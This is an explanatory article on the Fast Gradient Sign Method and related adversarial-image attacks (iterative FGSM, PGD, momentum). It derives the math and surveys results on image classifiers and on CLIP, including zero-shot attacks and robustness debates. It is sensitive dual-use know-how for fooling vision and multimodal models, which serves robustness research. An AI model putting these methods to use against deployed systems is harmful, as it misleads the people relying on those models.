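# The Fast Gradient Sign Method, from classification loss to image-text similarity and explanations

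## What are an adversarial image, an image-text model and a heatmap?

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) is a quick way of making adversarial images. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output for it. For example, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye took a photo of a cat that Inception v3, an image classifier with a thousand possible labels, labelled correctly. Athalye then chose an arbitrary label, "guacamole", and adjusted the photo's colour values until the classifier gave that label a probability of about 99%. No value changed by more than 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and the altered photo looks the same as the original.

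This was a targeted attack, meaning that the attacker chose the wrong answer in advance; an untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer. Athalye took a hundred small steps to reach the label "guacamole". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM, which changes every colour value by the same small amount in a single step, and applied it to classifiers. Researchers have since used gradient-based attacks on models that score how well a picture matches a sentence, and on the heatmaps that people use to explain those scores. All of these attacks use the gradient of a loss function.

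### Loss, gradient and budget

A loss function turns a model's output into one number, which is large when the output is bad. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a given label. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, a probability of 50% a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% a loss of 4.6. Athalye's program prints the loss for "guacamole" as it runs. The loss is 4.19 at step 10, 0.58 at step 20 and 0.0089 at step 100, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 1.5%, 56% and 99%.

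Developers use the loss to train the model in the first place. They change its weights, the internal numbers that determine what it computes, so that the loss on labelled examples falls. Lecture notes from MIT express this as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, X_i, y_i),$$

where θ stands for the weights, $X_i$ for a training picture and $y_i$ for its correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight rises, so it tells the training program which way to nudge the weight.

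An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture, which is also a list of numbers (Athalye's cat is 299 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers). The loss depends on these numbers as well as on the weights, so it has a gradient with respect to the pixels, called the input gradient, with one entry per colour value. If the entry for a pixel's red value is 0.4, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.004, and lowering it by 0.01 lowers the loss by about as much. If the entry is −0.4, raising the value lowers the loss instead. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the gradient shows whether to make each pixel brighter or darker.

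The attack relies on the same backpropagated gradients as training, as Inkawhich (2018) points out in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the programming library PyTorch. Backpropagation works backwards through the network from the loss, computing derivatives layer by layer, and the attacker continues it to the input. The attacker then changes the picture instead of the network's weights, either to raise the loss for the correct label (an untargeted attack) or to lower the loss for a chosen label (a targeted attack), as Athalye did with guacamole.

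Nothing so far keeps the picture looking like a cat. With enough freedom, an attacker could just replace it with a photo of guacamole. Attackers in this literature therefore accept a limit on the perturbation δ, the list of changes to the colour values, and the commonest limit uses the maximum norm:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

No single value may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but most programs rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so papers write the budget as a fraction of 255. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each value move up to eight levels in either direction. A value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, while a value of 3 can fall only to 0 because the result must still be a valid image.

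The maximum norm does not depend on how many values change. Changing all 268,203 values in the image by eight levels stays within a budget of 8/255, whereas turning one black pixel white far exceeds it, even though a viewer might miss the white dot. The norm therefore suits an attack that changes every value at once, but the budget is only a proxy for what people can see.

Goodfellow and colleagues observed that 8-bit images discard all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller differences. This argument does not apply directly to a budget of 8/255, because a change that large survives in the saved file. Whether it is negligible then depends on human eyesight. People can tolerate fairly large changes, at least in simple pictures. In Inkawhich's test on handwritten digits, the noise began to show at a budget of 0.15, or about 38/255, and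 people could still read the digits at 0.3.

Athalye's first guacamole picture, made at 2/255, stopped working when Athalye rotated it by 22.5 degrees. Athalye made a second picture at 8/255, averaging the loss over random rotations of up to 45 degrees either way and taking 300 steps. The classifier labelled this one guacamole even after rotation. Allowing larger pixel changes presumably helped, but we can't tell how much because the method changed too.

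### CLIP and its similarity score

Inception v3 can only choose from its thousand labels. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021, has no fixed list. It is a dual encoder, that is, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors in one shared space. An image encoder $f_I$ maps a picture $x$ to a vector, and a text encoder $f_T$ maps a text $t$ to a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP then divides each vector by its own length:

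$$z_I = \frac{f_I(x)}{\|f_I(x)\|_2}, \qquad z_T = \frac{f_T(t)}{\|f_T(t)\|_2}, \qquad s(x,t) = z_I^{\top} z_T.$$

After the division, both vectors have length 1 and can differ only in direction. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them, calculated by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the products. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

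At the start of training these scores mean nothing. OpenAI gave them meaning by training the two encoders together on 400 million pictures with accompanying texts, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, recounts. The training is contrastive. The program takes a batch of N matching pairs and computes the similarity of every picture to every text, which gives an N-by-N grid with the true pairs on its diagonal. It then adjusts both encoders to make the diagonal entries large compared with the rest. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, write the loss as

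$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(x_i,t_j)/\tau}} - \log\frac{e^{s(x_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(x_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right].$$

Each half of the formula is the cross-entropy loss again. In the first half, the task is to pick the right text for a given picture from the N texts in the batch. In the second, it is to pick the right picture for a given text. The number τ is the temperature. For the loss to be small, a matching pair's similarity only has to exceed that of the mismatched pairs by enough; it doesn't have to be near 1.

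A model that can pick the right text for a picture can also classify pictures if the texts describe classes. The user writes one description per class, such as "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each into a vector. CLIP labels a picture with the description whose vector is most similar to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has had no training on labelled examples for the task. The code page for OpenAI's *CLIP* reports that the model matched the original ResNet-50, an earlier classifier, on the standard ImageNet test without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. The week after the release, Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* reported 87.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a test with ten classes of small pictures, using only the class names as descriptions.

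### What the temperature does

Similarities are not probabilities. To get probabilities, CLIP passes them through a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, after first dividing every similarity by the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

OpenAI learned the temperature τ during training, with a limit so that dividing by τ could never multiply the similarities by more than 100. The published code multiplies them by 100, which is the same as dividing by a temperature of 0.01.

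That factor has a large effect. For example, a picture might have a similarity of 0.28 to "A photo of a cat" and 0.22 to "A photo of a dog".

| Scale (1/τ) | Scores entering the softmax | Probability of "cat" | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 and 0.22 | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| 100 | 28 and 22 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

With two labels, the odds depend only on the gap between the scores. Without scaling, the gap is 0.06 and the odds in favour of the cat are $e^{0.06}$, or about 1.06 to 1. With scaling, the gap is 6 and the odds are $e^{6}$, or about 403 to 1. The label is "cat" either way, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

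Without such a factor, the probabilities would be nearly useless, because a cosine always lies between −1 and 1. With a thousand labels, an unscaled softmax would give the right label a probability of only about 0.7%, even if its similarity were 1 and all the others were −1.

The drawback is that small differences in angle can produce very confident probabilities. In an example on OpenAI's code page, CLIP compares a picture of a diagram with the texts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and gives them probabilities of 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. Reversing the softmax shows that the similarity to "a diagram" was about 0.055 higher than the similarity to "a dog". In another example on the page, CLIP gives "snake" 65% and "turtle" 12%, and their similarities differ by less than 0.02.

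An attacker has to close these gaps to change the label. Suppose that a perturbation lowers the cat similarity in the table from 0.28 to 0.24 and raises the dog similarity from 0.22 to 0.26. Each similarity changes by only 0.04, but the label changes to "dog", with a probability of 88%.

Fort found shifts of this kind easy to produce. The attack used the gradient of the loss to change the pixels, just as an attack on an ordinary classifier does, and typically raised the probability of the chosen wrong class above 90% in fewer than a hundred steps. After one attack, CLIP labeled a picture of a cat "jet". It also matched the altered picture to "plane", and even to "vehicle that flies in the air", when Fort substituted those descriptions. Inception v3 can't be tested this way because its labels are fixed.

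Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, found that CLIP is still sensitive enough to small, invisible changes in an image that they could use the resulting shifts in its vectors to detect attacks on other models. This sensitivity matters beyond CLIP because developers have built its image encoder into larger models that produce text about pictures, such as LLaVA (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*).

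### Heatmaps and levels of access

A heatmap gives each region of an image a score for its importance to the model's output, usually displayed as a colour laid over the image. Babadi and Karimipour say people use heatmaps to audit and debug models and to judge how much to trust them, as a radiologist might check that a model's diagnosis of pneumonia is based on the affected part of the lung.

An attacker's ability to change a score or a heatmap depends on their access to the model. The usual terms for levels of access are those of NIST (2025), the US standards agency. With white-box access, the attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture, weights and training data, and can compute the input gradient directly. With black-box access, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access is anything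 in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data.

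## How does the original method work, and why does it use only the sign?

The Fast Gradient Sign Method changes a picture x, whose correct label is y, by adding the perturbation

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here J is the training loss, θ the weights and $\nabla_x J$ the input gradient. The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. Each colour value with a nonzero entry therefore rises or falls by exactly ε. A value whose gradient entry is 0.4 moves as far as one whose entry is 0.0004, although the loss is a thousand times as sensitive to the first. The method ignores this difference in sensitivity because of the way the budget works.

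### From a gradient to a sign

Goodfellow and colleagues get the formula by treating the loss as linear near the picture. For a small perturbation η,

$$J(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + g^{\top}\eta, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y).$$

The attacker has no influence on the first term, which is the loss for the unaltered picture. What remains is to make the dot product as large as the budget allows:

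$$\max_{\eta}\ \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\eta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every } i.$$

The limit applies to each colour value separately, so changing one value uses up none of another's allowance. The attacker can solve the problem one value at a time. The term $g_i\eta_i$ is largest when $\eta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and the full size ε, and it then equals $\varepsilon|g_i|$. Doing this for every value gives the FGSM formula, and the loss rises by about

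$$g^{\top}\eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1.$$

If an image has just three values, with a gradient of (0.4, −0.1, 0.002) and a budget of 0.03, the sign step is (0.03, −0.03, 0.03), which raises the loss by about 0.0151. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry just fits the budget, is (0.03, −0.0075, 0.00015). It raises the loss by only 0.0128 because it leaves most of the budget for the second and third values unused. The gap is usually much larger in a real image, where a few large gradient entries would keep the steps for a hundred thousand small ones far below the budget.

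The best step no longer uses the sign if the attacker must instead keep the Euclidean length of the perturbation within ε. This limit applies to all the values together, so the attacker raises the loss most by making larger changes where the gradient is larger. The best step is then $\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, the gradient rescaled to length ε. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that, to first order, the best attack of size ε in some norm raises the loss by ε times the gradient's size in the dual norm. The dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

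So the sign comes from the maximum norm, not from any property specific to neural networks. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) consider that norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice. They use the Euclidean norm instead because it also depends on how many pixels change.

The method is fast because it needs only one forward pass through the network, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute the gradient. Szegedy and colleagues, who first drew attention to adversarial images, had searched for each one with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine that was too slow for making them in bulk.

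### Chosen labels and valid pixels

For a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and lowers the loss for it:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\big).$$

The derivation is the same except that the attacker now minimises the dot product, hence the minus sign. With only two labels, the targeted and untargeted steps are identical, because making one label less likely makes the other more likely. They generally differ when there are a thousand labels, because the quickest way to make "cat" less probable might change the prediction to "lynx" when the attacker's target is "guacamole".

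Goodfellow and colleagues tried targeted steps only on random noise. They generated noise images the size of CIFAR-10 images and took one gradient step towards a chosen class. The network then classified the image as the chosen class every time for frog and truck, but only 24.7% of the time for airplane. The average success rate over the ten classes was 75.3%. They expected lower rates with more classes, since a step towards one class can also raise the probability of another.

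*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) found that targeted attacks on real pictures always needed larger changes than untargeted ones. The difference was modest and was smaller for larger images. The paper used an iterated attack, so we can't infer from these results how often a single targeted step succeeds.

To keep the result a valid image, the attacker clips every colour value to the range from 0 to 1:

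$$x' = \min\big(1, \max(0,\, x + \eta)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues' formula has no clipping step. Clipping keeps each change within the allowed limit, since it only moves values back towards where they started, but it weakens the attack wherever a value has no room to move in the attack's direction. The effect is small in most photographs and larger in scanned digits, where nearly every value is close to 0 or 1.

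### How small changes add up

The formula explains which direction to take, but not why such a tiny step should have any effect. Goodfellow and colleagues answer this with a linear model, whose output is the dot product of the picture with a list of weights w. The perturbation changes the output by $w^{\top}\eta$. If the attacker sets η = ε sign(w), every weight contributes in the same direction, and the output rises by

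$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n,$$

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. A larger image therefore gives the attacker more changes to add up.

For example, many classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. If every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001 and the budget is 8/255, each change moves the output by only 0.0000314, but together they move it by about 4.7.

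Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, the contributions mostly cancel out, and their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, about 0.012 here. The aligned perturbation changes each value by the same amount as the noise, but its effect is $\sqrt{n}$, or about 388, times as large.

If the output is the logarithm of the odds in favour of "cat", and "cat" starts with a probability of 90%, the aligned perturbation divides the odds by about 112 and lowers its probability to 7%. The random noise typically shifts the original 90% by about a tenth of a percentage point.

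The calculation assumes that the weights stay the same size however large the picture is, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that they shrink as the picture grows. Developers normally start training from random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√n, which keeps the signal from exploding or dying out from layer to layer. With m = 1/√n, the formula εmn grows as ε√n rather than in proportion to n.

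| Inputs | Weights of 0.001: aligned | Weights of 0.001: random | Weights of 1/√n: aligned | Weights of 1/√n: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (28 × 28, grey) | 0.025 | 0.0009 | 0.88 | 0.031 |
| 150,528 (224 × 224, colour) | 4.7 | 0.012 | 12.2 | 0.031 |

Going from the small picture to the large one multiplies the effect of an aligned perturbation by 192 with fixed weights and by about 14 with realistic starting weights. With realistic weights, the effect of random noise doesn't grow at all. In both cases, the aligned perturbation has √n times the effect of random noise.

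Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n growth for a wide class of networks before training, then tested whether it persists after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels square to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained separate networks on each size. Accuracy on images without adversarial changes stayed the same across sizes, but the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which determines how much damage a sign step does, still grew roughly in proportion to √n. The growth faded when they trained the networks hard enough on adversarial images.

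### What the first experiments found

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method mainly on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25. The table gives the error rates on the altered pictures and, where they reported it, the average probability that the model gave to its wrong answers.

| Model | Pictures | ε | Error rate | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
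| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A shallow softmax classifier has a single linear layer, while a maxout network has hidden layers whose units each compute several linear functions and output the largest value. The maxout network misclassified slightly fewer adversarial examples than the shallow classifier, but assigned much higher confidence to its mistakes. Averaging the outputs of twelve networks gave little protection, with an error rate of 87.9% even when the attack targeted only one of them.

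For logistic regression, FGSM is exact. The model computes the score $w^{\top}x + b$, and with labels of +1 and −1 the loss is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-y(w^{\top}x + b)}\big).$$

The loss depends on the picture only through the score, and it always rises as the score moves towards the wrong side. The sign step moves the score as far in that direction as the budget allows, so no other attack with the same budget can raise the loss more. The model confused 3s and 7s in 1.6% of the original pictures and 99% of the altered ones.

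These budgets are not directly comparable with the 8/255 that later work often uses. On MNIST, 0.25 is about 64/255, which is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope with changes of that size, as human readers do. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the pixel range.

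The original paper demonstrates an invisible attack on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's own rescaling. The attack changed the label, but this was one picture, and the paper gives no error rate for GoogLeNet. The paper's high error rates were therefore measured on small pictures, mostly with visible noise.

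### Training on the attack

Because FGSM is so cheap, developers can make new adversarial images throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on the average of the usual loss and the loss after an attack:

$$\tilde J = \tfrac12 J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac12 J\big(\theta,\ x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\ y\big).$$

The altered picture keeps its correct label, and the training program recomputes the perturbation as the weights change. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this training cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the new network misclassified one of these images, its confidence still averaged 81.4%. The new network misclassified 19.6% of images made against the ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of images made against the new one.

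The error rate on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. With 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, and a different rule for when to stop training, the error rate averaged 0.782% over five runs. The larger network had an error rate of 1.14% without adversarial training.

Training with random noise did not work as a substitute. Networks trained on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, and those trained with noise drawn uniformly from −0.25 to 0.25 misclassified 90.4%. As the calculation with 150,528 inputs shows, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any given list of weights, so it rarely gives the network a difficult example to learn from.

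Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain what the adversarial examples add. To first order, a sign step raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, so the training loss becomes

$$\tilde J \approx J + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x J\|_1.$$

Training on the adversarial images penalises large input gradients. Networks trained with this penalty directly gave closely matching results.

Weight decay penalizes large weights much less selectively than adversarial training does. For logistic regression, the loss after a sign step is $\log(1 + e^{\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^{\top}x+b)})$. Because the penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ is inside the exponential, it has almost no effect once the model classifies a picture correctly by a wide margin. (The formula printed in the original paper also multiplies the penalty by $y$, which is right for only one of the two classes.) Ordinary weight decay adds the penalty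 to the loss directly, so it remains however wide the margin is. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the adversarial budget, left the network with over 5% error on its training set.

The figure of 17.9% measures resistance to the same single step that the network trained on. Iterated attacks are a harder test.

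### Is linearity the cause?

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that the extreme non-linearity of deep networks creates tiny pockets of adversarial images, scattered through the space of pictures much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear, and that linear behaviour with many inputs is "sufficient to cause adversarial examples". Developers build networks from linear or nearly linear pieces because these are easy to train.

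Some of the evidence in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" counts well against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets. As ε varied for a single digit, the scores entering the softmax changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of values. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a shallow softmax classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The RBF network, which responds strongly only near a stored template, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases, and its confidence was close to zero when it was wrong.

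They also took the success of the attack itself as evidence, and this is weaker than it looks. The exact change in the loss along the path from the original picture to the altered one is

$$J(x+\eta) - J(x) = \varepsilon \int_0^1 \sum_i \mathrm{sign}\big(g_i(x)\big)\, g_i(x + t\eta)\, dt.$$

If the loss is linear, the gradient $g$ is the same everywhere on the path, and the integral is $\|g\|_1$, as in the derivation. But the attack can succeed even when the linear approximation is poor, as long as the gradient further along the path still agrees with the original signs more often than not. In the earlier example with 150,528 weights of size 0.001, if 40% of the weights had flipped sign for the whole path, the output would still move by 0.94, nearly 80 times the typical effect of random noise.

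Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how linear networks are along the path from a picture to its FGSM version. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. These units divide the possible inputs into a huge number of regions. The network is linear within each region, and its slope changes at the borders. Sotoudeh and Thakur devised a way to find every border on the line between two pictures. If the linear explanation were literally true, the line from a picture to its FGSM version would cross no borders.

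Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the FGSM path crossed many linear regions, and more than a random direction did over the same distance, with a median ratio of 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10. If these regions had almost the same slope, the network would still be close enough to linear for Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradients. On average, the gradients along the path differed from the gradient at the start by more than 250%.

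So the claim is not literally true of these networks. It is less clear what the 250% means for the attack, since gradients can differ in length without differing much in sign. Step size matters too. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues changed pixels by at most 0.5% of their range and found that the size of the gradient predicted a network's vulnerability almost perfectly, as a linear approximation implies. Sotoudeh and Thakur's illustrated example used a larger step of 3%.

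Tanay and Griffin object to the argument about dimensions. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the change εmn and the output $w^{\top}x$ that it has to outweigh both grow with the number of inputs, so their ratio stays the same. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, 51 times as many inputs, and trained a linear classifier on each size. Making the classifier get 99% of the digits wrong took perturbations of Euclidean length 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

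They also showed that linearity and 10,000 inputs aren't enough to produce adversarial images, by building a problem on which a linear classifier has none. The pictures are 100 pixels square, with random noise on the left half, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignores the noise and weighs all the pixels on the right about equally. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the black half at least mid-grey, and a person would then also doubt which class the picture belongs to.

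On their account, the important factor is how close the boundary between the classes lies to the pictures. Real pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If a classifier's boundary tilts along a direction in which the pictures barely vary, it still separates them almost as before, but it passes very close to all of them. In one of their calculations, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data.

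Tanay and Griffin produced this tilting through overfitting. They replaced 5% of the black-and-white pictures with pure noise and forced a classifier to fit every training picture. It tilted almost as far as possible, and barely visible perturbations fooled it. A second classifier, which was allowed to make some mistakes, barely tilted. Both classifiers were linear, so linearity cannot explain the difference. Tanay and Griffin suspected that a non-linear form of this tilting affects deep networks, but they did not test this.

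Their result on image size has not held up as a general rule. It conflicts with what Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found for convolutional networks on enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, perhaps because a well-regularised linear classifier learns much the same template at any resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square and trained 192 networks, each on a single size. They recorded the mean squared change that an iterated attack needed for a 90% success rate. Between 64 and 400 pixels, this change fell about 6-fold for photos of food and more than 20-fold for a task of identifying which AI system had generated an image, even for the most robust network at each size. For the food photos, the typical change per colour value fell from about 4.5 to 1.9 levels out of 255.

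If vulnerability grew strictly with √n, the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold. But most of these networks had been trained on adversarial images, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found to weaken the growth. So larger images seem to make attacks easier in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this is due to the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

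Some newer explanations don't rest on linearity. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) see no consensus on the mechanism and propose superposition. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet18, a full-sized network, they showed only that adversarial training changed superposition.

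In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural pictures of a class vary in about 20. A set that extends in nearly every dimension passes close to every picture, whatever it shows. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. This is a correlation, but they also derive the link between a set's dimension and its distance from a picture in a simplified model.

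The choice of explanation matters in practice because researchers use FGSM to measure how linear a model is. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), which is about altering images so that models can't learn usefully from them, treats a larger drop in accuracy under FGSM as a sign that a model is more linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements give reason to doubt this, because they found that networks trained to resist attack were more linear than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a path along the FGSM direction crossed about 3.4 times as many linear regions in ordinary networks as in networks trained with DiffAI, a method for making networks provably robust.

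## When is one gradient step enough?

One step is enough if most of the gradient's signs stay the same from the original image to the edge of the budget, which is more likely when the budget is small. If the loss curves too much, a full step can overshoot the point of highest loss and end at a lower one.

### How a full step overshoots

Suppose that a picture consists of one grey pixel, the classifier has two labels, and the budget is 8 levels out of 255. If the attacker raises the pixel by u levels, the loss for the correct label is

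$$J(u) = 0.5 + 0.18u - 0.03u^2.$$

The initial slope is 0.18, so the linear approximation predicts a loss of 1.94 after a full step, which corresponds to a 14% probability for the correct label. The actual loss curve peaks at 3 levels.

| Change in levels | Loss | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.74 | 48% |
| 3 | 0.77 | 46% |
| 8 | 0.02 | 98% |

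FGSM jumps straight to level 8 and makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. An attacker who moves one level at a time, recomputing the gradient after each move, changes the label at 2 and stops at 3, where the slope is zero.

The same thing can happen with many pixels. Write s for the signs of the gradient g, and H for the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Then

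$$J(x + \varepsilon s) \approx J(x) + \varepsilon\|g\|_1 + \tfrac12\varepsilon^2\, s^{\top}Hs.$$

The gain from the gradient grows with ε, but the effect of curvature grows with ε². If $s^{\top}Hs$ is negative, a full step lowers the loss once ε exceeds $2\|g\|_1/|s^{\top}Hs|$, which is 6 levels in the example. With one pixel, the attacker could take a shorter step, but that helps less in a real picture, because changing some pixels alters the gradient for the others, and the attacker has to recompute it to find out which signs have flipped.

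*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports steps that lower the loss in networks trained on single-step adversarial images.

Early ImageNet results also suggest that the linear approximation soon fails as the budget grows. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported that FGSM's error rate stayed at about 63% to 69% as the budget grew sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 levels. Their companion paper, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), found that accuracy under FGSM fell towards zero only as the budget approached 128 levels, when people could no longer recognise the pictures either.

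### Iteration, random starts and momentum

The companion paper introduced the basic iterative method, also known as iterative FGSM:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big\}.$$

The clipping now also keeps every value within ε of the original. Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to one level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8. Recomputing the gradient at each step deals with overshooting. With that budget, they found that one step towards the least likely label reduced an ordinary Inception v3's accuracy to 27.2%, while repeated steps towards it reduced accuracy to 1.8%.

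Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, uses the same update but starts from a random point within the budget:

$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad u_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon).$$

The random start helps when the gradient at the original picture is misleading. It also lets the attacker try again from another point if one run ends at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures per dataset. The runs reached many different maxima, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

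Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running total of past gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

Here $g_0$ is zero, α is ε/T for T steps, and μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step. Dividing each gradient by its size keeps an unusually large one from dominating the total. With μ = 0, the method is the same as iterative FGSM.

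Momentum mainly fixes a problem that iteration introduces. Attackers without access to a model often compute a perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it works on both. Dong and colleagues say that a single step "underfits" the model used to compute the perturbation, while plain iteration "overfits" that model by climbing to a maximum that other models don't share. The table gives the percentage of pictures misclassified in their tests and in those from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026).

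| Source of results | Perturbation computed on | Model attacked | FGSM | Iterative | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Inception v3 | Inception v3 | 72.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Dong and colleagues | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
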